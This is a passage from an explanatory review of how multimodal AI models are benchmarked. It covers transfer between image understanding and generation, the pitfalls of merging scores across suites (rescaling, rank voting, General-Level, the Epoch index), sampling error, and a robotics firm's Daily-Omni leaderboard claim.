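| One network for everything | One skill | 72.0 | 60.7 | 51.2 | 7.05 |
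| One network for everything | Both | 72.1 | 61.8 | 51.0 | 5.92 |
| Separate branch for all images | One skill | 66.8 | 59.5 | 57.6 | 7.72 |
| Separate branch for all images | Both | 62.1 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 7.97 |
| Separate branch for generated images only | Both | 72.1 | 62.4 | 64.0 | 7.90 |

Whether skill carries over in either direction depends on the model's design. Joint training slightly improved understanding but made the generated images worse when one network handled everything. In a model with a separate branch for all images, joint training improved generation but weakened understanding.

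The last design does well at both understanding and generation, but Wu and colleagues also gave it extra training in reconstructing partly hidden images. Their comparison includes no versions of it trained for only one skill, so the result shows that a model can avoid the trade-off, but not whether the two skills helped each other.

Understanding and generation helped each other more clearly when the tasks shared specific knowledge. Joint training improved both skills in vector graphics and in 3D spatial tasks, and training on geometric diagrams improved geometry problem-solving. *UMM-JEPA* (2026) summarises earlier controlled studies as showing that training on understanding helps generation, while the reverse effect is inconsistent. However, training on understanding did not help generation in the model that uses one network for everything.

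### The same knowledge as text and as a picture

*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can express the same knowledge in both text and images. Its benchmark, GapEval, has 646 questions, each with one version to be answered in text, such as "Who is he?", and another to be answered with a picture, such as "Generate an image of him."

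The table uses the world-knowledge questions. The fourth column is the product of the two accuracies, which is the share of questions a model would get right in both forms if success in one were independent of success in the other.

| Model | Text right | Picture right | Both right, if unrelated | Both right, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 88.2 | 58.5 | 51.6 | 52.2 |
| Ovis-U1 | 87.3 | 43.1 | 37.7 | 37.8 |
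| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 94.6 | 62.6 | 59.2 | 59.2 |
| Emu3.5 | 60.1 | 58.3 | 35.1 | 47.7 |

For nine of the 11 models, the actual figure is within two points of the one expected if the two skills were unrelated. Knowing whether one of these models can name something therefore barely helps predict whether it can draw it. Emu3.5 is a clear exception. As with WISE, a failed drawing doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

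Wang and colleagues summarise the mismatch with an item-response model, a method from educational testing. It gives each test-taker an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $\beta$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. GapEval estimates two abilities for each model, one for text and one for pictures, and turns the distance between them into a basic gap:

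$$\text{gap} = \frac{|\theta_{\text{text}}-\theta_{\text{picture}}|}{1+|\theta_{\text{text}}-\theta_{\text{picture}}|}$$

A difference of one unit gives a gap of 0.5, and a difference of three gives 0.75. A final adjustment raises the gap for models that often fail in both forms and lowers it for models that often succeed in both.

According to the supplement to *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, GapEval uses only one difficulty for all text answers and one for all pictures. This is a weakness because estimating a difficulty for every question, as item-response models normally do, shows whether low scores come from weak models or hard questions.

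The final adjustment also mixes general ability into the gap score. On counting tasks, Emu3.5 got 3% of its text answers right and none of its pictures, yet its gap score was 93 out of 100. The accuracies are easier to interpret than this score.

Wang and colleagues also tried to change what models know. They trained three models to link an object to the wrong name, such as calling a microwave a rice cooker, either when recognising it or when drawing it. The new link mostly stayed on the side they had trained. After recognition training, BAGEL scored 0.62 on recognition questions about the changed links, while its drawings hardly changed. (They had to mix in BAGEL's ordinary training data, because training on one skill alone destroyed the other, and that data may have reinforced the old link.)

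### Further training gives uneven gains

Luo and colleagues tested five ways to further train finished models. The table gives some of their results for BAGEL. DPG-Bench tests image generation from detailed prompts, MathVista tests mathematics with pictures, and MM-Vet uses open-ended questions about images.

| Further training | GenEval | DPG-Bench | MathVista | MM-Vet | GEdit-Bench, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
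| None | 78.8 | 84.1 | 71.6 | 65.9 | 6.35 |
| RecA | 83.1 | 85.2 | 51.6 | 66.1 | 6.80 |
| UniCoT | 77.9 | 83.5 | 73.0 | 64.5 | 6.92 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0 | 83.0 | 73.1 | 61.2 | 6.49 |
| IRG | 72.1 | 81.8 | 68.0 | 40.7 | 6.44 |
| UniGame | 85.8 | 65.8 | 72.2 | 60.7 | 6.48 |

No method improved all five scores. RecA, which trains a model to reconstruct images, improved generation and editing but lowered the MathVista score by 20 points. UniGame raised one generation score and sharply lowered the other, so two tests of the same skill can give opposite results. English editing improved with every method, but Chinese editing got worse with IRG and UniGame.

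The effects also vary between models. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered BAGEL's DPG-Bench score by about one point but reduced TokenFlow's from 71.3 to 22.2. *Generation Enhances Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models via Multi-Representation Generation* (2026) likewise found that training only on understanding sharply lowered generation scores. It also found that RecA improved generation but not understanding, while the paper's own method, UniMRG, improved both.

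### Sound and video

*Unifying Benchmarking for Unified Audio Models* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) extends UmniBench's self-questioning method from images to sound. In its benchmark, TORUS, a model makes and edits speech, music or other sounds, then answers 1,053 six-option questions about the results.

On TORUS, the best unified model, Audio-Omni, answered 52.4% of questions correctly, where chance is 16.7%. When a separate model, gpt-audio, answered questions about the same recordings, the score was 53.6%. Unified-IO 2's score rose from 21.7% to 48.6% when gpt-audio answered instead, so weak listening explains much of its low result. TORUS tests whether understanding and generation work together, not whether improving one improves the other.

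*Crossfeed* (2026) comes closer to testing transfer in audio. Two audio models generated recordings, scored them and trained themselves on the results, without outside data. Both improved on most benchmarks of understanding, judging and generation. One skill can evidently supply training material for another, but a gain in one may not spread by itself. The skills may also develop at different speeds. In *UALM* (2025), joint training improved audio understanding much faster than audio generation.

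For video, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) finds that most evidence comes from training experiments and mainly concerns carryover in one direction. Published scores for unified video models can also mislead. For example, *UniVideo* (2025) reports the understanding scores of its unchanged Qwen2.5-VL-7B component, so those scores can't reflect any effect of learning to generate video.

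## Can models be compared across different suites?

Scores from different suites can be merged into one ranking, but the order of the models often depends on how researchers convert units and weight tasks. Comparisons within one suite are safer, though two published scores may still come from different test conditions.

### Unlike units and a third model

Suppose model A answers 70% of a suite's questions correctly and scores 6.0 out of 10 for editing images, while model B scores 60% and 7.5. To average the results, a tester has to put them on one scale. A common method turns the lowest score on each task into 0 and the highest into 1:

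$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

The lowest and highest scores depend on which other models are in the comparison. The table adds either model C or model D to A and B.

| Comparison | Model | Questions | Editing | Questions, rescaled | Editing, rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With C | A | 70% | 6.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| With C | B | 60% | 7.5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | **0.83** |
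| With C | C | 40% | 7.0 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| With D | A | 70% | 6.0 | 1.00 | 0.73 | **0.86** |
| With D | B | 60% | 7.5 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| With D | D | 58% | 2.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ranking of A and B depends on which other model is included, even though their own scores stay the same. When C is included, it does so badly on the questions that the difference between A and B there looks small, and B ranks higher because it is better at editing. When D is included, it edits so badly that their difference in editing looks small, and A ranks higher because it is better on the questions.

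Fixed limits avoid this problem. If the tester multiplies the editing scores by 10, B leads by 67.5 to 65, whichever other models are tested. But this treats one editing point as equal to ten percentage points of accuracy, and nothing in either test justifies that. Unequal weights can also change the result, since A leads if the questions count for more than 60% of the total.

*Vote'n'Rank* (2022) applies voting theory to benchmarks and asks whether a high score on one task should make up for a low score on another, as it does in an average. A tester who thinks it shouldn't could rank models by their lowest score, which would leave A and B tied at 60.

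### Ranks instead of scores

A benchmark can avoid converting units by using only the models' ranking on each task. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares such a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Many of these benchmarks rank models by how often each one outperforms another on a task.

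In Zhang and Hardt's example, three models, here called P, Q and R, compete on nine tasks. A fourth model, S, then joins.

| Number of tasks | Order of the three models | Order after S joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Without S, P and Q have ten wins each and R has seven. When S is added, Q beats it on all nine tasks and P on only six, so Q leads P by 19 wins to 16. (The paper gives P 17, which looks like a mistake.) Adding S breaks the tie between P and Q, even though their order on each task stays the same.

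No method of combining ranks avoids every such problem. Zhang and Hardt adapt a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting. With at least three tasks and three models, a method that uses only ranks can't meet all of these conditions:

- No single task decides the whole ranking.
- A model that beats another on every task also ranks above it overall.
- The order of two models doesn't depend on which other models take part.
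- The method works for every possible pattern of ranks.

A plain average of scores on fixed scales meets the third condition, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. But averaging requires deciding how many points on one scale equal a point on another, which using ranks was meant to avoid.

### Why varied benchmarks give less stable rankings

The theorem doesn't show how unstable real rankings are, so Zhang and Hardt measured this on 18 language and vision benchmarks. They found that the more a benchmark's tasks differ in how they rank the models, the more easily its overall ranking changes. They observed this trade-off between diversity and stability in experiments but did not prove it.

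They define diversity as

$$W = 1 - \frac{12\,\Sigma}{n^2(m^3-m)}$$

for $n$ tasks and $m$ models. To get $\Sigma$, they add up each model's ranks over all tasks, take the difference between each total and the average total, and sum the squares of these differences. $W$ is 0 if every task ranks the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings are unrelated.

To measure stability in benchmarks that average scores, one study simulated replacing some of a task's reference answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task but keeps their order. Halving the gaps affects the ranking in the same way as halving the task's weight in the average, so the test is in effect a search for the weights that change the ranking most. For benchmarks that rank models by how often they beat other models, the study took the top fifth of the models and looked for weaker models that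 would change their order if added.

Diversity correlated with the share of model pairs that changed order, at 0.96 across the seven benchmarks of the first kind and 0.61 across the eleven of the second. OpenLLM, a varied set of six language tasks, had a diversity of 0.82. Even when every task kept at least half of its weight, the search found weights that moved one of OpenLLM's 100 models by about 45 places. On one part of HEIM, a benchmark for models that make images from text, adding weaker models reversed the order of up to 40% of the pairs among roughly the top five models.

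These are worst cases, and reasonable weights might change the order much less. Zhang and Hardt also did not test any suite with sound or video. But models are likely to rank differently from task to task in a suite that combines questions about film clips with speech and image editing, so their overall order may well change easily.

### General-Level

One way to reach an overall result is to compare each model with fixed reference scores. *On Path to Multimodal Generalist* (Fei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this with General-Level, which sorts models into five levels. The paper tests over 100 models on General-Level's companion suite, General-Bench, a set of more than 700 tasks.

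The levels depend on synergy, meaning that what a model learns from one task or modality improves its performance on another. Let $U$ and $G$ be a model's average scores on the understanding tasks and the generation tasks. $U^+$ and $G^+$ are the same averages, except that any score that doesn't beat the best specialist model counts as zero. $L^+$ is the average for text-only tasks, calculated with the same rule.

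| Level | Type of model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Specialist in one task | Its score on that task |
| 2 | Generalist without synergy | $(U+G)/2$ |
| 3 | Generalist with synergy between tasks | $(U^+ + G^+)/2$ |
| 4 | Generalist with synergy between understanding and generation | $2U^+G^+/(U^+ + G^+)$ |
| 5 | Generalist whose synergy extends to language | Also needs $L^+$ above zero |

The Level 4 score is a harmonic mean, so it is zero if the model beats no specialist at generation. Suppose a model scores 80 and 60 on two understanding tasks, where the specialists score 75 and 70. On two generation tasks it scores 50 and 40, and the specialists score 60 and 55. Its Level 2 score is 57.5. Only its score of 80 is higher than the specialist's, so $U^+$ is 40, $G^+$ is 0, and the model is at Level 3 with a score of 20.

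If the model's score of 50 on a generation task rises to 61, it beats a specialist at generation too. $G^+$ becomes 30.5 and the Level 4 score rises from 0 to 34.6, while the Level 2 score rises by less than three points. A small improvement near a specialist's score can therefore change a model's level even when a large improvement elsewhere may not.

The scheme assumes that when a generalist beats a specialist, synergy is the reason. The project's page, *Does higher performance across tasks indicate a stronger capability of MLLM* (multimodal large language model), explains that a direct test would compare a model trained on two tasks together with versions trained on each task alone, but retraining every model this way would cost too much.

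The assumption is weak, because a generalist may beat specialists by being larger or having more training data for the same task. It may also lose despite synergy, since specialists usually train on the task's own training set. In a talk on the scheme, Fei (2025) calls the comparison unfair but necessary. A level therefore reflects how a model compares with specialists more than whether its skills support each other.

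General-Level has one clear advantage over rescaling and win counts, which is that adding another generalist can't reverse the order of two others. A model's score depends only on its own results and the specialists' scores. In June 2025, Fei reported that few generalists beat the specialists and none had reached Level 5.

### MixEval-X

Another approach is to standardise the tests but keep separate rankings. *MixEval-X* (Ni, Song and colleagues, 2024) selects and adapts questions from existing benchmarks to resemble what people ask in practice. It has eight leaderboards, one for each pairing of input and output, such as video to text or text to audio.

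The method assumes that its sample of real requests is representative and that existing benchmarks contain suitable questions. Its model rankings correlate at up to 0.98 with rankings from crowdsourced votes, but that figure is the best of several results.

The leaderboards also use different units. Those for understanding give scores out of 100, while those for generated images, video and sound give Elo ratings. As with arena ratings, the gap between two Elo ratings is meaningful only if the models share opponents. Flux, which leads the image leaderboard with 1,054, therefore isn't necessarily better than HotShot-XL, which leads the video leaderboard with 1,024. No model on the three understanding leaderboards appears on the three for generated media, so these results can't show which models are good at both.

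### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Models that take several tests can link those tests together. The research group Epoch AI uses this idea in its Epoch Capabilities Index, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. It gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and predicts

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

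This is like the item-response model in GapEval, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions.

Suppose model X scores 73% on a hard benchmark and model Y scores 50% on an easy one. Model Z scores 50% on the hard benchmark and 73% on the easy one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and 73% when its capability is one unit higher. Z's scores therefore imply that the hard benchmark is one unit more difficult than the easy one. X's capability is one unit above the hard benchmark's difficulty, and Y's equals the easy benchmark's difficulty, so X is two units more capable than Y, although no benchmark was used to test both. The formula predicts that X would score 88% on the easy benchmark.

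Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because these models provide too few links.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is not strictly true, and their results include exceptions. On GeoBench, a multimodal benchmark, Gemini models did better than the formula predicted and several Claude models did worse. Some of these models showed the opposite pattern on a coding benchmark, which suggests that Google and Anthropic had concentrated on different skills.

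Applying the method to omni-modal models would be harder. A video generator such as HotShot-XL has no score on questions about videos, so only unified models could link tests of understanding to tests of generation. Even with enough unified models, a single score would be misleading if skill at generation doesn't rise with skill at understanding.

### The best case for an overall ranking

The strongest evidence for overall rankings also comes from Ho and colleagues. The formula explained 71% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. If models' skills were unrelated, one number per model would predict their scores badly.

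The estimated capabilities also predicted the length of the tasks that models can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time people need for them. These task lengths were not used to fit the estimates. The capabilities explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Combining benchmarks evidently removes some of the errors peculiar to each one.

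There is also a practical argument for weighted overall scores. Someone who can use only one model has to weigh its strengths against its weaknesses somehow, and published task weights are easier to question than a general impression. A model that beats another on every task should rank higher under any sensible weights.

This case holds well for broad comparisons between models whose scores tend to rise together, but it is much weaker for close comparisons between models with different strengths, such as A and B. For those, reporting that A leads if questions count for more than 60% of the total score is more useful, because readers can apply their own priorities.

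### When a model can't do a task

Many omni-modal models lack an input or output that a suite requires. Suppose a suite gives equal weight to answering questions, writing captions and editing images. Model E scores 80 on questions and 70 on captions but can't edit images, while model F scores 65, 60 and 50 on the three tasks.

| Treatment of the missing task | E | F | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip it | 75.0 | 58.3 | E |
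| Count it as zero | 50.0 | 58.3 | F |
| Multiply by the share of tasks supported | 50.0 | 58.3 | F |
| Multiply by the square root of that share | 61.2 | 58.3 | E |

Multiplying a model's average score on the tasks it supports by the share of tasks it supports gives the same result as counting the rest as zero. Li and colleagues use UniM's supporting rate this way to calculate relative scores, so items whose inputs a model can't accept effectively count as zero. One could discount scores less by multiplying by the square root of the share instead, but the choice is arbitrary.

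Whether to score a task a model can't do as zero or skip it depends on the purpose of the comparison. Zeros make sense in a test of any-to-any ability, because the missing ability is part of what the test measures. For someone who wants a model to caption videos, skipping the editing task makes more sense. The Epoch method also skips missing scores. This is fair if testers haven't run the benchmark, but it makes a model look better than it is if its developer withheld a bad result.

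### One model, one suite, three scores

A model's scores can differ widely even on the same suite. In *Boosting Omni-Modal Language Models*, the StepFun team reports a third score for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on Daily-Omni, in addition to the two conflicting scores. Two of the three teams also reported scores for the newer and larger Qwen3-Omni.

| Who reported the scores | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|
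| NJU-LINK Team | 47.5 | – |
| StepFun team | 51.5 | 57.7 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 62.1 | 71.9 |

Qwen3-Omni scores higher than the older Qwen2.5-Omni-7B in both rows that include it, by six and ten points. But if you took Qwen3-Omni's score from the StepFun team and the older model's from Zhou and colleagues, the older model would appear to be four points better. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's own scores vary by almost 15 points, and it isn't clear which difference in the tests caused this.

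Frame rate and picture size are possible causes, because research teams choose them differently. The StepFun team takes two frames per second, up to 120 per video, and makes the shorter side of each frame 448 pixels. For their suite, EvaOmni, Hu and colleagues take one frame per second and make the longer side 480 pixels. For a one-minute widescreen video, the StepFun settings provide about 5.5 times as many pixels. But for a 12-minute video, they provide only one frame every six seconds, which could easily miss a moment like the child's glance in the kitchen clip.

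Scores also depend on the prompt. If a model's score has a standard deviation of one point across equally good prompts, a developer who tries ten and reports the best score will gain about 1.5 points on average. An independent tester who uses one prompt for every model avoids this advantage, although the prompt may suit some models better than others. For captions and generated media, the judge model must also stay the same, since OmniCapBench's three judges rated the same captions very differently.

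Hu and colleagues tested all 24 models on EvaOmni with the same prompt and the same prepared videos, so the scores are much easier to compare than scores from separate papers. Test conditions still differed somewhat, because they ran some open models on their own computers and the commercial ones through the providers' services.

### Models and systems with tools

Some leaderboards list both single models and systems built from several parts. OmniGAIA, by Li, Jiao and colleagues, has 360 tasks that combine video, images or sound with web searches, page browsing and running code. A judge model checks each final answer against the reference. The newest entry in the table is from April 2026.

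| Entry | All tasks | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestra-o1-GPT-5 | 72.8 | 80.3 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.5 | 78.7 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 57.2 | – | – |
| OmniAtlas, built on a 30B Qwen3 model | 20.8 | 31.1 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 13.3 | 19.7 | 9.0 |
| OmniAtlas, built on a 7B Qwen2.5 model | 13.3 | 22.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 3.6 | 8.2 | 1.3 |

OmniAtlas is the benchmark team's own system. The version built on a 7B model scores almost four times as high as Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and ties with Qwen3-Omni, a 30B model. Much of that score comes from what the team added, so the tie doesn't show that the 7B model itself is as capable as the 30B one.

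Orchestra-o1-GPT-5 has the highest score, but the leaderboard has no entry for GPT-5 alone, so it can't show how much of the ten-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro comes from GPT-5 rather than the rest of the system. The lead is under two points on easy tasks and 18 on hard ones. This comparison is useful to someone choosing a complete system for such tasks. To compare the underlying models, a tester would have to give each the same tools, instructions and step limit.

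### Sampling error

A suite's questions are only a sample of those that its designers could have asked. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For 85% on Daily-Omni's 1,197 questions, this gives

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{1197}} \approx \pm 0.020,$$

or about two percentage points either way. The questions aren't fully independent, though, because they concern only 684 videos. A model that misunderstands a video may get every question about it wrong. In the extreme case, where it gets all the questions about a video right or all of them wrong, the margin would be about 2.7 points.

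Scores on parts of a suite have larger margins of error than the overall score. OmniGAIA's scores on food questions go up in steps of 5.6 points, which implies that the category has only 18 questions. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Orchestra-o1-GPT-5 there, 88.9 to 83.3, comes from a single question.

When two models answer the same questions, the comparison depends only on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose there are 100 such questions in Daily-Omni, and one model answers 60 of them correctly. It leads by 1.7 points with a margin of error of 1.6 points, which is just enough to exclude a tie. If there are 300 such questions and it answers 160 correctly, its lead is the same, but the margin of error is 2.8 points, too large to exclude a tie. Overall scores can't distinguish these cases, so testers need to publish each model's answer to every question.

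These margins don't account for differences in test conditions. The three teams' scores for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on Daily-Omni vary far more than sampling error would suggest.

### A robotics firm's model leads Daily-Omni

In July 2026, WITA-Omni Preview, a model from the Chinese robotics firm AgiBot (智元), ranked first on the Daily-Omni leaderboard with 85.21% (1,020 right answers out of 1,197). It also came first on six of the eight sub-scores, according to 证券时报's *智元大模型登上DailyOmni全模态理解榜单首位*. A more promotional article by 江 (2026), *智元全模态大模型，登顶全球第一！力压谷歌英伟达，跑赢大厂*, lists Qwen, Gemini, Doubao and Nvidia models among those WITA-Omni Preview beat.

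Neither article gives the runner-up's score. If the runner-up scored 84%, the order could easily be due to chance. WITA-Omni's lead over the best score in the Daily-Omni paper, 73.6%, is too large for sampling error to explain. But that lead is smaller than the gap between Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's highest and lowest scores, and neither article gives the frame rate or prompt used for WITA-Omni. WITA-Omni is probably better than the models in the paper, but its lead over current rivals is uncertain.

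The six first places add less evidence than they seem to. Two are for 30-second and 60-second videos, which together make up the whole suite, so they largely repeat the overall result. The other four are for question types. The suite has six types, with about 200 questions each on average, so a score of 85% on one type has a margin of error of roughly five points.

WITA-Omni could also have earned many of its points from the pictures and the wording, as Qwen3.5-Plus did without any sound. Testing WITA-Omni with the sound removed would show how much the sound adds to its score.

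Contamination, where test material ends up in a model's training data, is another possibility. Daily-Omni has been public since May 2025, and 江 reports that AgiBot used around ten million hours of material in one stage of training. Overlap is therefore possible, but these facts aren't evidence that it happened. Hu and colleagues chose recent videos for EvaOmni to reduce the risk, but that doesn't show how much contamination has raised scores on older suites. Comparing WITA-Omni's accuracy on Daily-Omni with its accuracy on similar questions about new videos would be more informative.

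江 presents WITA-Omni's Daily-Omni ranking as evidence that the model can interact naturally as part of a robot. The model produces speech, gestures and facial expressions, and AgiBot trained it to decide when to reply and to whom. AgiBot itself ran separate tests of spoken reasoning and conversation, and reports that the model came first in both. Daily-Omni has only multiple-choice questions about short recorded clips, so its ranking doesn't measure how well a robot speaks, moves or takes turns in a conversation.
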